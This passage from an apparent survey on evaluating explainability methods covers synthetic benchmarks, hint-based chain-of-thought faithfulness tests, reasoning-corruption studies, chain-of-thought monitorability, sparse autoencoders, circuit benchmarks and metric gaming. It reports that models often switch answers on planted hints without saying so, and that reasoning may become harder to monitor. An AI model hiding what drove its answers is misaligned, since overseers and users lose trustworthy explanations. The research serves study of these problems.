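A 2026 framework combines planted features with removal that the model has been trained to expect. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, started from FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds made of parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The correct importance of part j is the change in the model's output when the part disappears:

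gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j).

The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is a familiar input. This solves the problem of unnatural inputs without replacing the model, because the methods explain the same network that was trained on incomplete birds. The answer comes from the model's behaviour, so it is valid even where the model classifies birds badly.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to three other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then converted each silhouette into a time series by recording the distance from its centre to each point along its outline. For tabular data, they trained a network on a formula with three features. The table shows the average overlap between each method's attributions and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

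| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT (traces differences from a baseline back through the layers) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP (estimates SHAP values from samples) | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
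| T-SHAP (SHAP for stretches of a time series, better of two versions) | not tested | 0.42 | not tested |
| LORE (derives rules from a local decision tree) | not tested | not tested | 0.78 |

No method does well on all three kinds of data. The differences between methods on silhouettes are too small to rank them, because results vary widely from image to image, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 for most methods. LIME comes last in the silhouettes column but first on a second measure of whether the highlighted pixels are in the right places.

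KernelSHAP probably failed on time series in large part because of its settings. It treated each of up to 1,251 time points as a separate feature, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues gave it only a small set of reference data to keep the computation manageable.

The gradient scores almost perfectly on tabular data because it measures nearly the same quantity as the correct importance. Each feature there has 101 possible values from 0 to 1, and its correct importance is the change in output when it goes down by one step of 0.01. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change. KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients instead compare the input with a baseline of zero. Their lower scores show that they differ from this definition of importance, not necessarily that they misdescribe the network.

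The loan model has the same problem. For the applicant with all three features, only removing long residence changes the model's score, so long residence would get all the "correct" importance. The overlap measure would give the Shapley values only 0.25 out of 1, and would give a perfect rating to an explanation that named long residence as the sole reason, even though long residence never changes a decision.

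## Automated tests of explanations for language models

Concept-based explanations have replaced feature attribution as the most common topic in explainability research. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, which include the features learned by sparse autoencoders. Another 19% dealt with mechanistic interpretability, the study of circuits and other internal components, and 18% with feature attribution. Language models can also write out their reasoning, a kind of explanation that image classifiers don't offer. Researchers test all of these much as they test attributions, by planting something and looking for it in the explanation, or by removing something and seeing what changes.

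### Hints planted in the question

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. The chain of thought reads like an explanation of the answer. To check it, a tester can add something to the question that changes the model's answer, then see whether the chain of thought mentions it.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans, and the model approves an applicant with low debt but no steady income. A tester then adds a note to the file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal, and the model refuses the loan. If the model's reasoning mentions the missing income but not the note, it leaves out what changed the decision.

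Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). Such patterns changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning hardly ever mentioned them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, did so 39% of the time. Models that don't reason at length may do worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used a black square to mark one of the options. When a model switched to the marked option, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the non-reasoning models, mentioned the square 3% of the time, and three reasoning models did so 17% to 35% of the time.

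The largest of these tests covers 12 open-weight reasoning models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints towards a wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. A case counted only if the model switched to the hinted answer. The score is

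faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers).

The models switched in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were not strongly related to size. The rate was lowest for hints about an earlier conversation (35.5%) and highest for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%). A rougher keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who sees only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

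DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, against 39% in the Anthropic test. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. The choice of judge alone makes a large difference to the score. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways.

| Model | Keyword search | Keyword search, then a panel of three language models | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
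|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with the panel and seventh with Claude. A keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude judged whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me check" and then argues for B for other reasons passes the keyword search but may fail Claude's test.

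Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that omits a hint can be incomplete without being unfaithful. They planted hints for three small models, and at least 80% of the switched answers failed the hint test. When they replaced the reasoning in the failed cases with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint. They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was black squares or an answer hidden in metadata.

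The objection is fair against anyone who calls every omission a false explanation, but it is less helpful to the loan applicant, who gets one explanation and would want to know about the branch manager. When a model fails a hint test, its reasoning left out a factor that changed the answer. Passing shows that the reasoning mentioned this particular hint, which is weak evidence that it would also mention influences nobody planted.

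A tester can also plant the hint in the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning. The answers changed a great deal, which shows that the written reasoning shaped them. But DeepSeek-R1's explanations of its answers disclosed the influence in only 5.1% of cases with extreme hints and 35.3% of cases with plausible ones.

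### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic instead kept the question the same and altered the model's reasoning. They cut it short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler, and then had the model answer. If the answer is the same wherever the reasoning is cut off, it didn't depend on the rest. They found that the effect of these changes varied widely between tasks.

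This tests one part of faithfulness, whether the text has a causal effect on the answer. An explanation can fail because it was unnecessary, even if it is true. For example, the bank's language model might write "low debt is enough, so approve" when it would also have approved without writing anything. The sentence may still describe the model's rule correctly.

It is also easy to read too much into a pass. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested models on school maths problems whose solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, by 76 percentage points. Once Garcia deleted just the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying the stated answer. Garcia also put a wrong answer line after correct reasoning. Models with 3 to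 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, one with 14 billion in 30%, and one with 32 billion in about 1%. The flaw may therefore matter much less for large models. Garcia recommends first checking that the model can't answer from the question alone, then recording where the answer appears and corrupting each part of the reasoning in turn.

Current models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated how strongly models favoured each answer after every step. The models typically moved from passing guesses to a stable answer well before the end, often in a single step. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found that about 35% of the reasoning steps in Kimi-K2.6, a large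 open-weight model, had almost no causal effect. Even steps in which a model appears to check its own work can have almost no effect.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step without corrupting any text. They let the model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and calculated

importance = P(original answer, continuing after the step) − P(original answer, continuing before the step).

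In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in almost the same words, that it might have made a mistake. One of these steps left the probability unchanged, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised it from about 52% to 94%. A step with zero importance can still be necessary. If a model works out part of a logical formula correctly on every attempt, that step adds nothing to the probability, even though the answer depends on it.

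Training a model to pass these tests can invalidate them. *CRoS* (2026) describes models rewarded when cutting their reasoning changed the answer. They wrote an average of 350 tokens, and 41% of their steps were informative, compared with 1,890 tokens and 52% for models rewarded only for correct answers. Because the text contained less useful information, the final answer depended more on guessing, so almost any cut could change it.

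### Reasoning as a way to catch misbehaviour

Developers also use written reasoning to monitor models, usually by having another language model read it. Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. It is a kind of usefulness, because reasoning that omits a great deal can still reveal a plan to cheat.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two proxies for monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing, and some architecture changes improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make the reasoning more controllable. The researchers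 call both proxies imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

The effect of training can go in either direction. In earlier tests by OpenAI, models had little control over their reasoning, and they had even less after more post-training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that an extra stage of training can make reasoning easier to monitor. This stage rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's output, and it improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor.

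### Features from sparse autoencoders

If models do more of their work without writing it down, researchers have to look inside them. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's internal values as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. If a is the vector of internal values, it computes

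z = ReLU(W₁a + b₁), â = W₂z + b₂.

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and each column of W₂ is the direction that feature adds to the layer. In the classic version, training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ·Σzᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero. Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

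The simplest score measures reconstruction. Researchers run the language model with â in place of a and measure how much worse it predicts text. Suppose its prediction error is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with the layer set to zero and 2.4 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has then recovered 7.6 of the 8.0 points, or 95%. The missing 5% can still matter, because small increases in prediction error can represent large losses of ability. When Gao and colleagues at OpenAI put an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 in 2024, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The score measures how faithfully the features together reproduce the layer, so a high score doesn't establish that any one feature has a meaning people could grasp.

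Language models can both write and test descriptions of a model's features. One model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "mentions of debt". Another reads the description and some new passages, and predicts where the feature is active. The score measures how well these predictions match the feature's actual activity. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this procedure in 2023 for single neurons. The score depends on which passages are used. If a feature responds only to dogs, the description "animals" will score well on random passages, because few of them mention animals, but badly on passages about cats.

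A description can be right about when a feature is active but wrong about how the feature affects the output. A good description score also doesn't show that the language model learned anything. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the features got description scores similar to those from trained models. The randomization test revealed the same problem with some attribution maps.

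Other researchers test whether features are useful for a task. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, uses 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. One task is to detect a concept in a text. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Sparse autoencoder features averaged about 0.70. A much simpler method scored about 0.94. It subtracts the model's average internal values for texts without the concept from those for texts with it. When the researchers chose the best feature for each concept using labelled examples instead of the features' automatic descriptions, the autoencoders' average rose to about 0.92, so most of the gap came from the choice of feature.

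AxBench's other task is steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's internal values so that it writes about the concept. A language model rates the output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while steering with autoencoder features scored less than 0.2. Arad and colleagues replied later in 2025 that the features that best detect a concept are often not the ones that produce it. Choosing features by their effect on the output improved steering by a factor of two to three, which made autoencoder features competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

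Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on sparse autoencoders in March 2025. The team trained detectors for harmful requests and tested them on kinds of request absent from the training data. A linear detector on the raw internal values was almost perfect. Detectors built from a few autoencoder features generalised clearly worse, and retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team therefore made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

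These results are strong evidence against using the features when the concept is already known and labelled examples of it exist. They don't show that the features are unfaithful, and a feature that succeeded at detection might still have a misleading description. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts nobody had thought of. A developer who doesn't yet suspect that a lending model responds to the branch manager's opinion has no labelled examples to build a detector from. A fair test of that use would compare how many real problems people find with and without the features.

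### Circuit benchmarks

A circuit makes a claim about which components matter, so it can be tested by disabling the others. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, does this for four language models of up to 8 billion parameters, with tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It keeps the circuit running normally and gives everything outside it the values from a contrasting input. If m is the model's performance, its measure of faithfulness is

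faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)],

where "nothing" means that every component has its replacement value.

The small network that computes the loan score has one unit for "income or debt" and another for residence. For the applicant with all three features, the whole network gives 0.9. Replacing both units' values with those for the applicant who has none of the features gives 0.1. Keeping only the income-or-debt unit's original value gives 0.7, so that unit's faithfulness is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. The residence unit's faithfulness is 0.25. If m is the decision instead of the score, the income-or-debt unit has a faithfulness of 1 and the residence unit 0.

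Faithfulness can exceed 1. Suppose a third unit lowered the applicant's score by 0.2, so that the whole network gave 0.7. A circuit without that unit would give 0.9 and have a faithfulness of 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. Its better performance would make it a less accurate description of the network. MIB therefore computes two scores over a range of circuit sizes. One is the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards a method for finding the components that help performance. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the whole model's behaviour.

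In the first results, the best methods estimated the effect of each connection from gradients or learned which connections to switch off. A high score means a few components reproduce the behaviour on the benchmark's inputs and with its replacement values. The circuit may still fail on other inputs, a problem that certified circuits solve for small networks. A low score means the circuit is missing something or its parts interact badly with the replacement values.

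Keeping and disabling components doesn't test researchers' claims about what those components represent. MIB tests these claims in a separate track. For example, a researcher might claim that one unit in the loan network represents "income or debt". To check, they run the network on an applicant with only long residence, who scores 0.3, but copy in the unit's value from an applicant with steady income. If the claim is right, the score should rise to exactly 0.9. Methods that used labelled examples to learn where a variable was located did best on this track, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. Both tracks measure faithfulness, but not whether knowing the circuit would help a developer repair the model faster.

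### Language models as simulated readers

Language models have taken the place of people in many of these tests, by judging whether reasoning relied on a hint, predicting when a feature was active and rating steered text. They are fast and cheap. Young paid $48.99, about half a cent per case, for Claude Sonnet 4 to judge all 10,276 cases.

Language models can also replace the human participants in forward simulation. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models' explanations of themselves this way in 2023. For example, if a lending model explains that it approved an applicant because of their low debt, a reader would expect it to approve another applicant with low debt and no steady income. The tester then runs the lending model on that second applicant to see whether it does. The share of correct expectations measures how faithful the explanation is, as a reader would understand it. For the language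 models of 2023, this share was low and did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

A test with a simulated reader needs a control condition without the explanation, because the reader may be able to predict the answer from the question alone. The explanation also must not give away the answer, because a reader who sees "so the answer is B" can predict B without learning anything about how the model works.

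Even with these controls, only a comparison with people can show what this automated score predicts about them. A language model can apply a thousand rules without getting tired, so a long explanation may help it but be useless to a loan officer. The language model may also share training data with the model under test and fill gaps in the explanation from its own knowledge. The loan model's attributions could lead a careful person to wrongly predict a refusal, and whether a language model makes the same mistake does not show how many people would.

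Checks of language-model judges against people are often small and cover easier tasks. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time on whether reasoning mentioned a hint. Moshkovitz and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 questions about each of the 617 papers in their survey, more than 12,000 answers in all. They checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 70% to 96%. In both cases the language model only had to find something in a text, which is easier than predicting what a person would learn from it.

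Du and colleagues gave language models the harder task of judging which steps in a chain of thought had changed the answer. The best judge without special training scored about one ninth of the highest score that noise in the measurements would allow. Training judges for the task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong and much less when it was right. A judge's rating of a step is therefore closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness. The text may contain too little information about which steps mattered, in which case human readers would do no better.

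Even a simulated reader that gives the same answers as people to most individual questions can misjudge explanation methods. If it handles long explanations better than people do, it will overrate every method that produces them.

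## Why automated metrics disagree

In the loan model, {I} scores better than {R} on sufficiency, but {R} scores better than {I} on comprehensiveness. Both scores are calculated exactly from the eight-row table, so sampling error cannot explain the disagreement. A lender choosing whether to explain the approval by the applicant's steady income or by their long residence would pick income based on sufficiency and residence based on comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues introduced these two metrics together, both as measures of faithfulness.

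### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) calls two metrics rank-non-equivalent if they rank some pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders. One such pair is enough, even if such reversals are rare, so the loan model proves that sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent.

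Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four yes/no features on which infidelity also disagrees with both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. An input with all four features scores 20, and removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which feature is removed. Infidelity compares the attributions with these four drops. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the explanation is the two features with the highest attributions.

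| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First, second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second, third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third, fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each row is best on one metric. The first is perfect on infidelity because it matches the four drops exactly, but its top two features alone produce a model score of only 1 out of 20. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't especially strange.

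### Three choices inside a metric

To locate the source of these reversals, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite metrics in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional. For an explanation e of the output for input x, it is

Faith(e) = A [ ℓ(ω) ], with comparisons ω drawn from ν.

The distribution ν determines which altered inputs x′ the metric compares with x. The rule ℓ uses the scores s(x) and s(x′) to determine which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. The rule A combines the results, usually by averaging them. A rewritten metric must rank every pair of explanations as the original does.

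The table rewrites comprehensiveness and sufficiency so that higher is better for both, then applies them to the applicant with all three features.

| | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input x′ | x without the named features | x with only the named features |
| Favourable response | A large drop: s(x) − s(x′) | A small drop, or a rise: s(x′) − s(x) |
| Combination | Average (of one comparison) | Average (of one comparison) |
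| Result for {I} | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 |
| Result for {R} | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 |

The two metrics combine results in the same way, but they use different applicants and count opposite responses as favourable. Steady income scores well only on sufficiency because low debt can replace it.

Like comprehensiveness, the deletion test measures how far the model's output drops, but it removes features in several steps. PGI (prediction gap on important features) counts any change in the output, up or down. If removing a feature raised the loan score, that would count for the explanation under PGI and against it under deletion. The main difference between infidelity and faithfulness correlation is that infidelity combines results by averaging and faithfulness correlation by computing a correlation.

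Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this form. It does not cover ROAR, which trains a new model instead of comparing one model's outputs.

### Faulty metrics or an incomplete question

One response to the disagreement is that some metrics are wrong. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose three principles for a good metric. The explanation it favours should be able to change when the input changes, and when the model changes. Its scores should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs. They argue that metrics based on a fixed reference answer violate the first or second principle, and that metrics based on altered inputs violate the third. Their own metric, AXE, measures how well the top-ranked features predict the model's output on the dataset. Of the nine metrics they compare, only AXE satisfies all three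 principles.

But the third principle is disputable. If steady income and low debt always occurred together in a bank's records, AXE would have to score {I} and {D} equally, whichever of the two the model used. Equal scores are reasonable for someone studying the bank's past customers, but not for a new applicant who has low debt and no steady income. AXE therefore assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether explanations should be true to the model or to the data.

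Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that anyone can make an explanation method win by defining a metric that scores explanations on how close they are to that method's output. Published metrics can also favor a method in less obvious ways. Occlusion, which scores each word by the effect of removing only that word, provably gets the best possible result on two of them. A method's win on a metric therefore can't show that the metric was the right one to use.

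Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that faithfulness is incompletely specified. People agree that a faithful explanation must represent the model accurately, but the explanation {I} could mean "steady income was enough" or "the score depended on steady income". Nobody can check its accuracy without first choosing between these claims, and the choice depends on what the explanation is for. The rewritten metrics reproduce the original rankings exactly, so the metrics disagree because they define different quantities, not because they make errors in estimating the same one.

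This argument is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which more data could not reconcile. It is less convincing as a general account, because the functional covers only metrics that compare a model's outputs on different inputs. A circuit researcher might say that an explanation is faithful only if it describes the model's internal computation, which is a disagreement about what faithfulness means. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to metrics for attributions and selected features. They also accept that ordinary measurement error occurs, for example when two programs approximate the same distribution of altered inputs differently.

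### The reasons a US lender must give

A use governed by law should be a good test of the idea that an explanation's use determines what faithfulness means. A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The official interpretation of the regulation requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It doesn't require the lender to explain how each factor affected the decision or to use a particular method for choosing the reasons.

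In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing which factors to name in a notice to a declined applicant, and the bank later applied to patent it. The procedure groups related features into factors and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference applicant among them. The notice lists the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure ranks notices of a given length exactly as a metric in their framework would. The metric replaces sets of factors with the reference applicant's values, then measures how closely the resulting change in score tracks the share of the notice's factors in each set.

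They conclude that the setting does justify one choice, using a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and should show applicants where they fell short. One of the regulation's examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration used a more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

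In the loan model, for example, long residence accounts for 0.2 of the difference in score between the applicant with none of the three features and the applicant with all three. It could therefore appear on a notice as a reason for refusal, even though it never changes a decision. The approved applicants with the lowest score, 0.7, all lack long residence too, so comparing the first applicant with any of them correctly attributes none of the difference to it.

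The setting does not determine how to treat factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction in risk if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
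| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the bank's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the last column would solve this problem, but if two factors were each enough to trigger the same penalty, both would get a score of zero, because correcting only one of them would change nothing.

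Shanklin and colleagues do not resolve this question or how to justify the procedure's other two components. A statute, a detailed regulation and a clear purpose were enough to settle one of the two choices they examined, and most uses of explanations have much less guidance.

### How often metrics disagree

The examples so far show only that metrics can disagree. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues measured how consistent metrics are in practice in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They trained one network on CIFAR-10 photographs and scored four attribution methods on all 10,000 test images. They also scored an edge detector, which marks the outlines in an image without using the network.

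They first tested whether a metric ranked the methods in the same order for every image, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

A value of 1 means the ranking is always the same, and 0 means it is no more consistent than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any version of a metric was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank varied less. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to whether it will give the best explanation of a new image.

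The metrics also disagreed with each other. SHAP and a gradient-based method did best when the test removed the most important pixels first. The edge detector and one other method did best when it removed the least important pixels first, which should make the output fall slowly. Because the edge detector ignores the network, a metric that can give it a top score can't be a reliable test of faithfulness by itself. The results also depended on the replacement pixels, with the gradient-based method coming first for average colours and SHAP for random ones. Tomsett and colleagues caution that results from one network and one dataset show only that such failures can happen.

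For image classifiers, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) reports that metrics which remove pixels step by step tend to rank methods similarly to those that correlate attributions with changes in the output. Researchers who pick several metrics from only this group may therefore see more agreement than they would with a wider selection. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changing how the networks are trained so that metrics rank methods more consistently. That could improve a benchmark but would not help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

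Tests of language models' written explanations have the same problem. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two faithfulness metrics on a set of commonsense questions. Averaged over four models, the metrics disagreed in 48% of cases about whether the explanation was faithful, which is about as often as two coin tosses would differ.

In Young's study of planted hints, the panel-based method and Claude agreed on 73.1% of the 10,276 cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.06, almost no better than chance, for hints that appealed to a professor's opinion. The two methods' overall faithfulness rates differed by 13 percentage points. Each rate had a margin of error of less than one point, so a larger sample would not remove the difference.

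People who use explanations at work need a way to choose between them. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

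Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation in that study was below 0.5. When 24 data scientists were shown pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. Automated metrics are supposed to provide a better way to decide, but data scientists who can choose the metric can still end up with their favourite method.

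### Raising a score without improving the explanation

A researcher can exploit this freedom by trying several settings and publishing the most flattering result. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) tested how much a researcher could gain this way. It scored three attribution methods with a deletion test, varying the number of pixels removed at each step, the replacement values and whether the attributions were normalized. These options were based on choices common in the literature and gave 18 combinations for each of four image datasets.

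On handwritten digits, replacing pixels with random noise put plain gradients first and LRP last, but replacing them with a blurred version of the image put LRP first. On chest X-rays, any of the three methods could come first, depending on the settings. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, plain gradients stayed first in all the published comparisons, but some settings reduced their lead to almost nothing.

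Wickstrøm and colleagues also lowered LRP's score on the digits from 25.2 to 7.9, where lower is better. Part of that drop is probably a change of scale, because larger steps mean fewer points under the curve. A change of scale doesn't explain the reversals in ranking, since every method in a comparison used the same settings.

As a remedy, they rank the methods under every combination of settings and average the ranks. Plain gradients ranked first on three of the four datasets under the standard settings, but last in this average. LRP and KernelSHAP were almost tied for first. This approach needs far more computing, and somebody still has to decide which settings to include.

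Another way to raise a score is to search for explanations that maximize it. Zhou and Shah did this openly for a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They maximized comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over explanations of every length. Their search ranked the words one at a time, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. Its explanations scored 0.72, compared with 0.65 for LIME and 0.58 for SHAP.

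The researchers then checked whether the search had merely exploited the metric. Its explanations also did best on a related measure, the share of words that had to be removed before the decision changed (25%, compared with 28% for LIME). When the researchers planted words that determined the correct answer, the search ranked between first and fourth among six methods at finding them. So optimizing a metric does not always make it useless, at least for this model. But the gain on the target metric did not reliably predict results on the other tests, and reporting only the target score would have made the search look better than it was.

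Researchers can also raise the score by changing the model. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) trained a detector to recognise whether a text was a complete film review, only the highlighted words or only the remaining words. Their system sent complete reviews to the original model. It reported full confidence in the original answer when given only the highlighted words, and no confidence in it when given only the remaining words.

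With the trick, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for one explanation method, while accuracy on complete reviews did not change. Random highlights scored 0.65 with the trick, compared with 0.38 for the best method without it. The trick works because texts with words removed are easy to tell from real reviews. An auditor who sees only the scores could not detect the trick, but one who can run the model could test it on shortened texts that still read naturally.

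### What a report of a metric should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions because they argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it. The same is true of an explanation's score. In the loan model, every choice in the table changes a number even though the model, the applicant and the explanation stay the same.

| What to state | Example | One choice | Another choice |
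|---|---|---|---|
| Output explained | Sufficiency of {I} | Score: 0.2 | Decision: 0 |
| Baseline | Sufficiency of {R} | Applicant with no features: 0.6 | Average over all eight applicants: 0.15 |
| Perturbations | Infidelity of the Shapley values | All sets of features: 0.045 | One feature at a time: 0.06 |
| Aggregation | Squared error of the Shapley values over all sets | Average: 0.045 | Worst case: 0.09 |

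Researchers should also repeat the evaluation with other reasonable settings for each choice and report whether the ranking of explanations changes. Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several metrics and investigating why scores vary between inputs. Earlier papers published only averages, which hid this variation. Wickstrøm and colleagues add that researchers should report results separately for each dataset, because an average over datasets can hide a reversal.

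Sufficiency ranks {I} above {R} with either baseline, whether the output being explained is the score or the decision. Comprehensiveness ranks {R} above {I} with either baseline if the output is the score, but gives both explanations zero if it is the decision. A lender who has to explain the approval can therefore give steady income as the reason, but one who has to explain the score must still choose between the two metrics.

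## Experiments with people

A lender with two metrics that disagree about two explanations can also show both explanations to people and measure which one helps them more with a task. The choice of task can reverse the result, just as the choice of metric can.

### Five kinds of task

The table applies five common tasks to the loan model.

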